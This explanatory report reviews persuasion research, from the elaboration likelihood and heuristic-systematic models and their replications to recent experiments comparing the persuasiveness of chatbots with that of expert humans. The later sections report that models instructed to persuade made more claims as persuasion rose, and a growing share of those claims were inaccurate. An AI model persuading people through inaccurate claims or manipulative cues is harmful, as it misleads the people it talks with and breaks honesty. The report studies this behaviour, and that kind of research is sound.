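# Which Users and Situations Are Most Susceptible to Persuasion by Conversational AI

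## What makes a person weigh an argument or follow a cue?

Conversational AI systems are computer programs that answer people in ordinary language and can continue a discussion for as long as the person wants. Some of these discussions change people's minds about a tax, a medicine, a candidate or a purchase. The size of the effect varies from person to person, and for the same person from one occasion to the next. Susceptibility is how much a given attempt at persuasion sways a person compared with how much it sways others.

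An account from the late 1970s still guides much of social psychologists' research on persuasion. Its central idea is that people sometimes change their minds because they have weighed the arguments, and sometimes because of a cue, a feature such as apparent expertise, length or friendliness that can sway people who do not examine the arguments.

### Attitudes, persuasion and manipulation

An attitude is a person's overall evaluation of a thing, a person or a policy. Researchers usually measure it on a rating scale, such as 0 (strongly against) to 100 (strongly in favor). Persuasion, in the broad sense that suits work on AI, means using communication to change what someone believes, prefers or does. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) uses the word more narrowly, for any change in attitude that results from exposure to a communication. Psychologists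 have concentrated on attitudes because, as *Psychological Processes Underlying Persuasion* (Petty and Briñol, 2008) explains, beliefs, emotions and behavioral tendencies contribute to a person's overall evaluations, which in turn affect how the person acts, feels and thinks. But a change in one of these doesn't always change the others. For example, someone may come to accept a factual claim about a policy without liking the policy any better, so measuring belief and measuring attitude can produce different results for the same conversation.

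Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or by bypassing or exploiting their judgment. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) contrasts it with rational persuasion, in which the persuader's goals are open and the attempt succeeds only if the evidence survives the listener's scrutiny. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists familiar tactics: nagging, playing up a fear, making someone doubt her own judgment so that she relies on the manipulator's, and threatening to sulk if she makes the wrong choice. A threat to sulk is made openly, so secrecy alone cannot define manipulation. According to *Interpersonal Manipulation*, the most influential account also fails. That account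 treats manipulation as trickery, an attempt to make someone violate what the manipulator considers proper norms of belief, desire or emotion.

The distinction between cues and arguments only partly matches the one between manipulation and honest dealing. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper on manipulative tactics in language models, gives emotional framing as an example of influence that can work through cues instead of merits. However, O'Keefe argues in *Argumentation studies and dual-process models of persuasion* that trusting an expert is often perfectly rational for someone who cannot look into the matter. And a listener who examines every argument with care may still be misled by made-up evidence, or by a speaker who gives only true reasons and leaves out those on the other side.

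### The elaboration likelihood model

Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed the elaboration likelihood model partly to make sense of contradictory results. Researchers had found that an expert speaker sometimes persuaded people better than a non-expert, sometimes no better, and sometimes worse. Results for nearly every other variable they had studied were similarly mixed.

Elaboration is how much a person thinks about the content of a message. Someone who elaborates a lot attends to the message, compares it with what they already know, works out its implications and reaches their own verdict. Petty and Cacioppo imagine the Secretary of the Treasury proposing a tax reform. One citizen goes to the library, consults tax attorneys and recalculates his own taxes under the new system. Others approve because the Secretary seems credible, or disapprove because they find any tax increase unacceptable.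 Petty and Cacioppo assume that all of these people want to hold a correct opinion but differ in how much work they are willing or able to do to reach one. Nobody could examine every message they receive in a day as closely as the first citizen does.

The amount of elaboration depends on both motivation and ability, and neither is enough alone. Motivation rises with involvement, which is how much an issue matters to a person because of its consequences, their values or how they will look. It also rises with need for cognition, a trait that reflects how much a person enjoys and seeks effortful thinking, which psychologists measure by questionnaire. Ability depends on what the person already knows about the subject, how comprehensible the message is, whether they can go over it again, and whether something distracts them. A person who wants very much to get the answer right but cannot follow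 the arguments may have to rely on the speaker's reputation.

In the model, a person who is both motivated and able to weigh the arguments responds to them with thoughts of their own. Mostly favorable thoughts move the attitude toward the message, and mostly unfavorable ones move it away, so a weak argument can leave an attentive listener more opposed than before. For the change to take hold, the person must also adopt the new thoughts and store them in memory. Petty and Cacioppo call this attitude change through weighing arguments the central route. If motivation or ability is missing but the situation offers a cue, the attitude may shift by the peripheral route, with little thought about the arguments. Without a cue, the person keeps the attitude they had.

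Most persuasion falls between the extremes, so the word "route" is a little misleading in suggesting two separate paths. As elaboration rises, people give more weight to arguments and less to cues. O'Keefe warns against reading the model as a claim that careful thinkers ignore credibility entirely or that careless ones ignore argument quality entirely.

A listener can also put effort into judging a message without elaborating on its arguments. He may reason that a speaker who argues against his own interests is probably sincere, and therefore probably right. Petty and Cacioppo class the result as peripheral because none of this thought concerns the merits of the proposal. They compare the listener to a student who hasn't studied for a multiple-choice exam and picks "b" because "a" is seldom correct and "c" has already come up twice.

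### What counts as an argument

In this theory, an argument is any information in a message that helps a person judge the merits, as they see them, of what the message recommends. The same item can therefore be an argument to one person and a cue to another. Petty and Cacioppo describe an imaginary cigarette advertisement with a couple riding through mountain scenery above a list of twenty reasons to buy the brand. A smoker over fifty who worries about tar might study the list. For a teenage smoker who cares mostly about the impression he makes, the rugged picture is the relevant information. A teenager who does not smoke may only notice that there are twenty reasons and think slightly better of the brand for it.

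Researchers define argument quality as how convincing an argument is to people who think about it carefully. They test messages on such people, then label a message "strong" if it draws mostly favorable thoughts and "weak" if it draws mostly unfavorable ones. O'Keefe objects that this defines strength by its effects and leaves open what makes an argument good. He thinks the strong messages in the classic studies were better by ordinary standards, with more relevant evidence and less self-interested sources, but the studies cannot show that this is why they worked. Even people who think carefully tend to give a single example too much weight relative to a statistical summary.

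So an argument can be strong in the technical sense and still be false. If a listener can't check an invented statistic, it may pass every test he knows how to apply.

### One feature, several roles

The model accounts for contradictory findings about a speaker's credibility by giving credibility different roles depending on how much people are thinking. When people are thinking little, credibility is a cue, and they agree with an expert regardless of the quality of the arguments. When people might or might not think carefully, credibility affects whether they do; Petty and Briñol cite work in which people examined a message more carefully when the source's trustworthiness was in doubt. When people are already thinking hard, credibility can bias the thoughts that an ambiguous message brings to mind. Occasionally a feature of the source is itself evidence, as when an attractive person endorses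 a beauty product.

A credible source can even make a message less persuasive. In experiments that Petty and Briñol describe, people read a message promoting a new pain reliever and learned only afterward whether it came from a federal research agency or from a class report by a 14-year-old. Attributing the message to the agency made strong arguments more persuasive but weak ones less so, because readers of the weak arguments had already thought of objections and the respectable source gave them more confidence in those objections.

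Similarly, adding weak arguments to a case can make it more convincing to people who aren't thinking about them but less convincing to people who judge each one on its quality. The first group may just count the arguments.

High involvement makes people think more, but not necessarily impartially. Petty and Cacioppo distinguish relatively objective elaboration, in which people try to find the truth, from biased elaboration, in which something pushes their thoughts in one direction. A couple comparing mortgages can be fairly objective because they want the best loan and do not much mind which bank offers it. Parents deciding whether their children are delinquents have a conclusion they would rather avoid. One-sided knowledge can also bias people who have no preferred conclusion, because someone who mostly knows the case for one side will find that side easier to defend.

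### What happens to the attitude afterward

Petty and Cacioppo predict that attitudes formed by weighing arguments (the central route) will last longer, resist attack better and predict behavior better than attitudes formed from cues. They reason that a person recalls their existing thoughts about the subject many times while evaluating arguments, which strengthens the connections among those thoughts and makes the attitude easier to remember. A person who relies on a cue may recall them only once. Someone who has weighed the arguments can also use those thoughts to answer an opponent, and is more confident because they remember thinking the matter through.

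Briñol and Petty (2015), in *Elaboration and Validation Processes*, report a set of studies in which a message in favor of a minority group reduced prejudice equally in people who thought hard about it and people who did not. But the reduction lasted longer and held up better against later opposing messages in the people who had thought hard.

A short-lived change in attitude can still affect behavior if the person votes or buys before it fades. Petty and Cacioppo add that acting on a cue may give someone more reason to think about the matter afterward, which can leave them with a lasting attitude. The mechanism does not depend on the arguments being true. On this theory, someone who has reasoned carefully from invented evidence should be harder to correct than someone who was persuaded merely because they liked the speaker.

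### The heuristic-systematic model

Shelly Chaiken independently developed a similar theory, which she tested in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (1980). Systematic processing corresponds roughly to the central route. Heuristic processing means applying a learned rule of thumb, such as "experts know best" or "a longer argument is a stronger one." Her model is more explicit about when people stop thinking. According to Chaiken and Ledgerwood's *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing* (2015), people prefer the least effort that will make them as confident in a judgment as they want to be. If a rule of thumb is enough, they stop there. If not, they think systematically until they are confident enough or run out of capacity. A person may therefore skip the arguments because the matter is unimportant or because they already feel sure. The model also allows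 both kinds of processing to happen at once. A credible source can add to the effect of strong arguments, lose its effect when the arguments are plainly weak, or influence how people interpret ambiguous ones. Chaiken and Ledgerwood present this as a difference from Petty and Cacioppo, who in their view treated the routes as mutually exclusive. But Petty and Briñol's version also allows a source to bias careful thought, and the difference between the theories now looks small. Chaiken's model gives motives a larger role. Besides wanting to be accurate, people may want to defend a position they care about or get along with whoever they are talking to, and either motive can bias both their use of rules of thumb and their careful reasoning.

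### How experiments measure susceptibility

To measure how much a conversation changes people's views, researchers need to know what those views would have been without it. They randomly assign some participants to the persuasive conversation and the rest to a control group, which has no conversation or one about an unrelated subject. Suppose average support for a policy rises from 50 to 58 on a 100-point scale among people who talked with a chatbot, and from 50 to 51 in the control group. The effect is 7 points, because one point of the rise would have happened anyway.

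For a yes-or-no outcome, the effect is the difference between two percentages. If 20 percent of the control group sign a petition and 26 percent of the chatbot group do, the effect is 6 percentage points. It is also a 30 percent increase in signatures, which sounds larger. Many papers also use "percentage points" for movement on a 0-to-100 attitude scale.

A moderator is a trait or circumstance that makes an effect larger or smaller. To show that age is a moderator, researchers must compare the effect among older people with the effect among younger people, each measured against a control group of the same age. The control groups are needed because older people who are more favorable after the conversation may have been more favorable before it. If a sample is split into two equal groups, the margin of error on the difference between their effects is about twice the margin on the overall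 effect, and reducing it to the same size requires four times as many participants. Experimenters can distract people at random but cannot assign them an age or a need for cognition, so when a trait appears to moderate persuasion, the actual moderator may be something correlated with it.

### Why "who is most susceptible?" has no single answer

Distraction lowers people's ability to think about a message. Petty and Briñol report that it makes weak arguments more persuasive, because it interrupts objections, and strong arguments less persuasive, because it interrupts agreement. Personal relevance has the opposite effect, making strong arguments more persuasive and weak ones less so. The theory therefore cannot predict who is easier to persuade unless the quality of the arguments is specified.

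This table illustrates the point with invented numbers. The upper rows show how many points each kind of argument moves each group, and the lower rows show the average when a persuader mixes the two kinds of argument.

| | Careful thinkers | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| Strong arguments | 12 | 7 |
| Weak arguments | 0 | 5 |
| Average, 90% strong | 10.8 | 6.8 |
| Average, 20% strong | 2.4 | 5.4 |

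When 90 percent of the arguments are strong, careful thinkers move 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 0 = 10.8 points and other people move 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 5 = 6.8. When only 20 percent are strong, the others move more, by 5.4 points compared with 2.4 for careful thinkers. In general, if a share *p* of the arguments is strong, careful thinkers move 12*p* points and the others move 5 + 2*p*. At *p* = 0.5, both groups move 6 points, and an experimenter would find no difference between them.

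People's character does not differ between the two lower rows. A researcher who tested only a well-argued chatbot would correctly find that careful thinkers are more susceptible than everyone else, while one who tested only a poorly argued chatbot would correctly find that they are less susceptible. The gap between the upper rows is a better sign of who was thinking, because argument quality makes a difference of 12 points for careful thinkers and 2 points for everyone else.

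Which group is in more danger depends on whether the strong arguments are true. If they are true and the weak ones are worthless, the greater concern is the people who move 5 points for no good reason. If the strong arguments rest on fabricated evidence, both groups are misled, and the careful thinkers are misled more.

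## How well do the classic persuasion experiments hold up?

Much of the evidence for the elaboration likelihood model comes from experiments that Petty, Cacioppo and their collaborators ran on American university students in the 1970s and 1980s. Later researchers pooled the results, repeated some of the studies and questioned what the experiments had measured.

### The exam experiment

*Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981) reports one of the best-known persuasion experiments. Petty and his colleagues played 145 University of Missouri students a recorded speech arguing that seniors should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their major before graduating. The researchers expected students to oppose the idea. The students thought they were rating the recording for possible broadcast on campus radio.

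The experimenters varied three things independently, splitting the students in half on each. Students read either that the university might change its policies the following year or that any change would come in ten years, long after they had left. They were told that the speech drew on a report by either the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, led by a Princeton professor, or a class at a local high school. They then heard either eight strong arguments or eight weak ones. One strong argument was that such exams had reversed a decline in test scores at other universities. One weak argument was that a friend of the author's had taken a comprehensive exam and now had a prestigious academic job.

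The table gives each group's average attitude toward the exam on a standardized scale, where higher numbers are more favorable. Students who heard no speech averaged −0.18.

| | Exam next year | Exam in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Strong arguments, Carnegie Commission | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Strong arguments, high school class | 0.61 | −0.12 |
| Weak arguments, Carnegie Commission | −0.38 | 0.25 |
| Weak arguments, high school class | −0.58 | −0.64 |

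Among students who might have to take the exam, attitude scores were about 1.1 points higher with strong arguments than with weak ones, while the expert source added only about 0.1. As the model predicts, the pattern reversed among students who would not have to take it, with strong arguments adding about 0.3 points and the expert source about 0.7.

The evidence is weaker than the table makes it look. Each group had about 18 students, and the result for expertise was barely statistically significant. Only two of the eight groups differed reliably from the students who heard no speech, and both had heard strong arguments for an exam that could affect them. Weak arguments may have pushed some students away from the proposal, but the study was too small to confirm this.

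Petty and colleagues also inferred careful thinking from the pattern of attitudes. In their memory test, students remembered about as many arguments whether or not the exam could affect them, and those who remembered more did not agree more. How students evaluated the arguments apparently mattered more than how many they remembered. A 1979 experiment by Petty and Cacioppo gives more direct evidence of careful thinking. *Effects of Involvement on Persuasion* (Johnson and Eagly, 1989) reports that personal relevance in that experiment increased favorable thoughts about strong arguments and unfavorable thoughts about weak ones.

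### Counting arguments, distraction and the enjoyment of thinking

Chaiken had already found a similar pattern in 1980, varying the number of arguments instead of their quality and the speaker's likability instead of expertise. Involved participants changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two and were unaffected by likability, while uninvolved participants responded to likability but not to the number of arguments. Petty and colleagues objected that listeners can notice that a message has many arguments without thinking about any of them, so the number might itself be a cue. They therefore used eight arguments in both versions of their exam speech.

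Petty and Cacioppo tested that possibility in 1984 by varying the number and quality of arguments separately. *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Priesler, 1985) cites the result as evidence for a rule of thumb that longer messages are better. Participants who seemed to rely on such rules agreed more with nine arguments than with three. Involved participants responded to quality instead, and reacted especially unfavorably to nine weak arguments.

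Involved people responded to the number of arguments in Chaiken's study, but uninvolved people did in Petty and Cacioppo's. The results could be reconciled if Chaiken's extra arguments were good ones, which gave careful readers more to agree with, and if a likable speaker was the more noticeable cue for everyone else. This explanation is plausible, but it was made to fit results that were already known. Because the model lets one feature play several roles, it can accommodate either result unless the researcher specifies the role in advance.

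Advertisements produced the same pattern as the exam speech. In Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann's *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, students saw a magazine advertisement with strong or weak arguments and an endorsement from either sports celebrities or ordinary citizens. The strength of the arguments mattered more to students who were highly involved with the product, and the endorsers mattered more to the rest.

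Involvement affects people's motivation to think about a message. To test the effect of their ability to think about it, Petty, Wells and Brock (1976) had students listen to a message about tuition while recording where X's flashed on a screen. According to Macmillan's *The Effects of Distraction on Persuasion*, a textbook summary, mildly distracted students favored a tuition cut when the arguments for it were strong and opposed it when they were weak. Argument strength made no difference to highly distracted students. The textbook concludes that distraction switched them to the peripheral route. That conclusion goes slightly beyond the result, which suggests that they had stopped weighing the arguments but does not show that they followed a cue instead.

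Cacioppo, Petty and Morris (1983) also tested a lasting trait, need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys thinking. They selected students who scored high or low on a questionnaire measuring it and gave them strong or weak arguments to read. Argument quality made a bigger difference to the high scorers. Of the founding results, this is the most directly relevant to the question of which people are easy to persuade, but it is also the one that later researchers have had the most trouble repeating.

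### Three kinds of involvement

By the late 1980s, there were enough experiments on involvement for a meta-analysis, which statistically combines results from many studies. Johnson and Eagly found 38 studies and concluded that researchers had used "involvement" to mean three different things. In some studies, involvement came from a person's values, as with attitudes toward abortion. In the exam experiments, it came from outcomes, meaning a person's chance of getting something they want, such as a degree. In the third group, participants expected to express or discuss their opinions afterward and cared about the impression they would make.

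The table shows how much more or less a message persuaded highly involved people than less involved people. Differences are in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's scores vary. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, a difference of 0.3 would be 7.5 points.

| Source of involvement | Studies | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | 15 | −0.28 | −0.58 |
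| Outcomes | 20 | 0.31 | −0.26 |
| Impression on others | 5 | −0.17 | −0.17 |

(Two studies appear in two rows because they varied two kinds of involvement.)

Only the middle row has the reversal that the elaboration likelihood model predicts. People whose values were at stake changed their attitudes less than others did, whether the arguments were strong or weak, although the gap was smaller with strong arguments. Johnson and Eagly infer that these people were defending an existing attitude. People who expected an audience also changed slightly less, perhaps because a moderate position is easier to defend in front of strangers. That effect may be superficial, since in one experiment it disappeared when the researcher cancelled the discussion.

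Petty and Cacioppo replied in 1990 that there was no need to distinguish kinds of involvement. They argued that personal importance generally makes people think more, and that people whose values are at stake also differ in other ways that can bias their thinking, such as how much they already know. The meta-analysis could not rule this out, because participants knew a considerable amount about the issue in 9 of the 15 studies on values but little or nothing in 15 of the 20 studies on outcomes. Johnson and Eagly acknowledged that the kind of involvement and prior knowledge varied together. They suspected that the effects of outcome involvement might be limited to issues on which people have barely formed an attitude.

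The Purdue University dissertation *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion* tested the role of knowledge directly in two experiments. The expected interaction between involvement and argument strength appeared only among people who knew little about the topic. This supports Petty and Cacioppo's view that knowledge matters, but it also means their best-known result applies to fewer people.

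### A pattern that depended on the laboratory

Johnson and Eagly found that the reversal in the middle row came mostly from studies by Petty, Cacioppo and their colleagues, plus one by another researcher with a doctorate from Ohio State University. For convenience, they called this group the Ohio State researchers. In the group's studies, outcome involvement raised persuasion by 0.56 standard deviations when the arguments were strong and lowered it by 0.58 when they were weak. In everyone else's studies, it raised persuasion by 0.14 with strong arguments and 0.01 with weak ones, and neither effect was distinguishable from zero.

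Petty and Cacioppo thought it more important to their theory to compare how much argument quality affects involved and uninvolved people. The published averages allow a rough estimate of this difference, because subtracting the effect of involvement for weak arguments from its effect for strong ones gives the same result as subtracting the effect of argument quality at low involvement from its effect at high involvement. The result is 0.56 − (−0.58) = 1.14 for the Ohio State studies and 0.14 − 0.01 = 0.13 for the others, so the discrepancy remains under this comparison.

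Johnson and Eagly could not explain why the Ohio State group's results differed from those of other researchers. They asked 182 students to rate the arguments from the various studies and found no sign that the group had used a sharper contrast between strong and weak arguments. The group may have been better at making students feel involved, but 40 percent of the studies on outcomes had no usable check of whether students felt that way. It may also have been less likely to publish disappointing results than researchers with less invested in the theory.

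The studies also covered a narrow range of topics. Of the 20 studies on outcomes, 16 concerned college issues, and 11 of those concerned comprehensive exams. One study with a clearly contrary result asked students about essay exams as an alternative to multiple choice. Johnson and Eagly suggest that the students' extensive experience with both formats may have outweighed any argument. The meta-analysis could not test whether careful thought makes persuasion last, because all of its studies measured attitudes soon after the message.

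Carpenter's 2015 meta-analysis was more favorable to the theory. It found that argument quality had a larger effect under conditions that should encourage thinking than under conditions that should discourage it, as the theory predicts. This makes it hard to dismiss the general pattern as the work of one laboratory. However, if researchers tend not to publish null results, the average effect in the meta-analysis will be too large.

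### Repeating the need-for-cognition experiment

Researchers can avoid selective publication by announcing a replication beforehand and reporting the result whatever it is. Many Labs 3, a project in which many laboratories repeated the same set of studies, reported on the 1983 need-for-cognition experiment in 2016. It did not find the original result that people who enjoy thinking are more sensitive to argument quality than people who do not.

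Petty and Cacioppo responded that the Many Labs procedure differed from the original in ways that could hide the effect. Luttrell, Petty and Xu (2017) tested this by running both the Many Labs procedure and a revised one, and found the expected pattern only with the revised one.

The original replicators then repeated that comparison with 1,219 people in nine locations, as reported in *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*. With the revised procedure, need for cognition again changed the effect of argument quality, but much less than Luttrell and his coauthors had found. This interaction accounted for about 2.4 percent of the variation in attitudes that the rest of the statistical model left unexplained, with a plausible range of roughly 0.6 to 5.3 percent. The larger sample did not clearly confirm the earlier evidence that the revised procedure worked better than the Many Labs one.

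So the effect is probably real but small. An experiment would need a little over 300 participants for an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size, and about 1,300 if the true effect is at the bottom of the range. A study with 145 participants, like the exam experiment, would miss an effect of the estimated size about half the time. A single study that finds no role for need for cognition is therefore weak evidence against one unless the study is large, and a small study that finds a large role has probably overestimated it.

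### Is the definition of a strong argument circular?

O'Keefe objects that researchers define strong arguments by their effects. A sharper form of the objection is that the theory could never be proven wrong about strong arguments. Researchers classify an argument as strong if it produces favorable thoughts, but the theory also uses those thoughts to explain why the argument persuades careful people. If a supposedly strong message failed to persuade them, the researcher could conclude that it had actually been weak.

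The pretest partly answers this objection. Researchers sort the arguments using one group of people and then try them on another, which may respond differently. The definition also doesn't cover people who are not thinking carefully. Researchers predict that strong arguments lose much of their advantage when an exam is ten years off, or when the listener is watching for X's on a screen. That prediction can fail, and outside the Ohio State group it often did.

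Independent ratings also support the researchers' labels of arguments as strong or weak. In Johnson and Eagly's study, 182 students judged how hard each argument would be to refute, without having to list their thoughts or say whether they agreed, and their ratings matched the labels. In the studies on outcomes, the strong arguments averaged 9.4 on a 15-point scale and the weak ones 6.9. The strong arguments were therefore only somewhat above the middle of the scale, and many of the weak ones were mediocre rather than absurd.

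None of this explains what makes the strong arguments strong. *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak' Arguments* (2002) examines the original messages against both standards for good argument and readers' responses. *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*, by Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken, separates the desirability of a policy's promised consequences from their likelihood, which the older experiments had combined. In their experiment, texts that promised more desirable consequences were more persuasive.

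An argument that a new exam will double graduates' salaries may seem strong to readers because the consequence is so desirable, even if there is no reason to expect it. Careful reading protects people from this kind of manipulation only if they also ask how probable the consequence is and have some way to find out.

### Are cues and arguments different things?

Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, proposed replacing the two routes with one. In their "unimodel," a cue and an argument are both evidence from which a person draws a conclusion. Someone who thinks "experts are usually right, and this speaker is an expert, so the exam is a good idea" is reasoning from premises to a conclusion, just like someone who thinks "exams raise test scores, and higher scores are good, so the exam is a good idea." Pieces of evidence differ in how much effort they take to process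 and how relevant the person thinks they are.

On this view, the classic experiments had a serious flaw. They compared short, simple cues with long, complicated arguments, so nobody could tell whether uninvolved people preferred cues or just whatever was easy. In the exam experiment, for example, students read about the source's expertise in a line of background text before the speech began. To judge the arguments, they had to follow eight of them, with elaborations, through headphones.

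Kruglanski and Thompson therefore varied length and difficulty separately. When they described the speaker's credentials at length, so that judging his expertise took work, the credentials influenced involved participants more than uninvolved ones, which reverses the usual finding. Short arguments early in the message could sway people who were not trying very hard.

Petty, Wheeler and Bizer replied the same year that the elaboration likelihood model had never tied cues to sources or arguments to messages. In the model, a feature of either a source or a message can serve as evidence or as a cue. They maintained that processes still differ in kind, since forming a pleasant association with a celebrity is not much like drawing an inference.

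The reply is a fair defense of the theory, but the criticism of the experiments stands. A result such as "expertise mattered only to uninvolved people" depends on expertise having been easier to judge than the arguments. In the exam experiment, even the participants had trouble separating the two. Students who heard strong arguments rated the speaker's qualifications at 7.6 out of 11, while those who heard weak ones gave a rating of 4.9. The gap was smaller, 6.8 to 5.7, between students told that the source was a Princeton professor's commission and those told it was a high school class. Students were apparently judging expertise from the arguments at least as much as from the stated credentials.

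### A message must be understood first

Before the two-route theories, William McGuire had offered a different account of why some people are easier to persuade. His reception-yielding model has two steps. A person must first receive the message, which means attending to it and understanding it, and must then yield to it, which means accepting what it recommends. The chance of persuasion is roughly the product of the two:

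P(persuasion) = P(reception) × P(yielding)

The same trait can make people more likely to understand a message but less likely to accept it. Intelligent people, for example, are more likely to follow a complicated argument but also more likely to spot its flaws. In an invented example, people of low, middling and high intelligence have a 40, 70 and 90 percent chance of understanding a message, and those who understand it have a 70, 50 and 30 percent chance of accepting it. Their chances of being persuaded are then 28, 35 and 27 percent, so the middle group is the most susceptible.

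Rhodes and Wood (1992) tested these ideas in a meta-analysis. As predicted, people with moderate self-esteem were easier to influence than those with low or high self-esteem. Rhodes and Wood attributed this to poor reception of the message among people with low self-esteem and reluctance to yield among those with high self-esteem. Less intelligent people were easier to influence than more intelligent people, with no peak in the middle, which suggests that most of the messages were simple enough for nearly everyone to follow.

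The exam experiment may not contradict McGuire, even though students who remembered more of the speech did not agree with it more. The experimenters had checked beforehand that both versions of the speech were about equally easy to understand. If most of the students understood it, differences in comprehension had little chance to affect the result.

McGuire's model implies that making a message clearer increases persuasion most among people who had trouble understanding it. If everyone in the invented example understood the message, the chance of persuasion would rise from 28 to 70 percent in the least intelligent group. It would be 50 percent in the middle group and 30 percent in the most intelligent group, almost the same as before for the latter. Unlike a recorded speech, a chatbot can rephrase a point as often as someone asks, so it may persuade some people who would not have understood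 the speech.

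## Does conversational AI persuade through its arguments or through cues?

Early large language models, the systems that run chatbots, persuaded people about as well as human communicators did. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found a difference of only 0.02 standard deviations. But most of its comparisons involved a single written message, and the models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. More recent experiments with full conversations and newer models have found that AI can be more persuasive than people, and that it is most persuasive when it makes many factual claims. It is harder to tell whether those claims work as arguments or as a cue.

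### The size of the effect

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest experiments. In them, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged two to ten rounds of messages with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated the statement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The control group had no persuasive conversation.

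Talking with a model changed people's attitudes more than reading a message it wrote. A conversation with GPT-4.5 shifted attitudes 3.6 points (52 percent) more than a 200-word message from the same model. For GPT-4o, the difference was 2.9 points (41 percent).

The researchers then varied the models and their instructions to see what made them more persuasive. Models whose initial training used ten times as much computation were only 1.6 points more persuasive. Post-training, the further training that shapes how a model behaves, could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o, probably the same size, differed by 3.5 points. In another test, the researchers generated at least a dozen candidate replies at each turn and sent the one that a second model predicted would be most persuasive. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3 that open Llama models achieved without it. Tailoring the conversation to the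 individual added less than half a point.

The models' instructions also mattered. Each model followed one of eight strategies, including telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values, and "deep canvassing," in which the persuader draws out the listener's own experiences. Supplying facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the bare instruction.

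Most of these differences correlated with the number of checkable factual claims an AI made in a conversation, which Hackenburg and his coauthors call information density. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. Across all experimental conditions, information density explained 44 percent of the variation in persuasive effect.

Accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. Fact-checking software, which the researchers validated against professional fact-checkers, rated 81 percent of all claims as accurate. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to supply facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, up from fewer than 10, and the accurate share fell from 78 to 62 percent. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points, with 30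 percent of its claims inaccurate.

### AI against expert persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with people who persuade others for sport or for a living. They collected 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether their partner was a human or an AI. The AI persuaders were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4.20, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and ChatGPT-4o. In the experiments on attitudes, which covered ten British policy questions, the researchers instructed every model to supply information.

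The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they practiced against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

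The table shows how far each group moved attitudes and how much further the AI moved them. The bottom row compares the coached debaters with the AI from the same study, while the other rows pool three studies.

| Human persuaders | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tournament performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
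| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI persuaded people more than coached debaters did until the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. The debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI without limits produced 294 words in less than a second. With the limits, its effect fell by 4.2 points and it tied with the debaters. The number of factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Listeners' ratings of the strength of its arguments, and of how much they had learned, fell by about 12 points out of 100. Their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and how well the AI understood them fell by about half as much.

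The advantage extended to donations. In a separate experiment, participants talked with either Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude increased it by 21.3 pence.

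### What a long list of claims might be doing

Listeners may take the central route, treating each claim as an argument and moving a little closer to the conclusion when they find that the claim supports it. A persuader with 37 claims would then persuade them more than one with 12. Alternatively, listeners may not examine the claims closely and just notice how many there are. Petty and Cacioppo found in 1984 that uninvolved people agreed more with nine arguments than with three, whatever their quality, and a chatbot that instantly produces 300 words of statistics may make a similar impression.

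Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) mention both possibilities and add a third, that a persuader who makes more claims is more likely to make one that a particular listener finds convincing. They say that their data cannot distinguish among the three. The third is a form of persuasion through arguments, since the listener is still responding to what a claim says, but it implies that most of the other claims do not help persuade that listener.

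Some of their results suggest that the AI persuaded people through its arguments. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, so people were probably not just impressed by length. But the number of claims could itself be the cue. The ratings of argument strength don't rule this out, because someone impressed by a long list of facts would probably also say that the arguments were strong.

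Other results seem to favor cues. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether listeners thought their partner had lied or made things up. Listeners may still have been thinking about the claims, because even careful thought cannot expose an invented but plausible figure about hospital waiting times unless the listener can check it.

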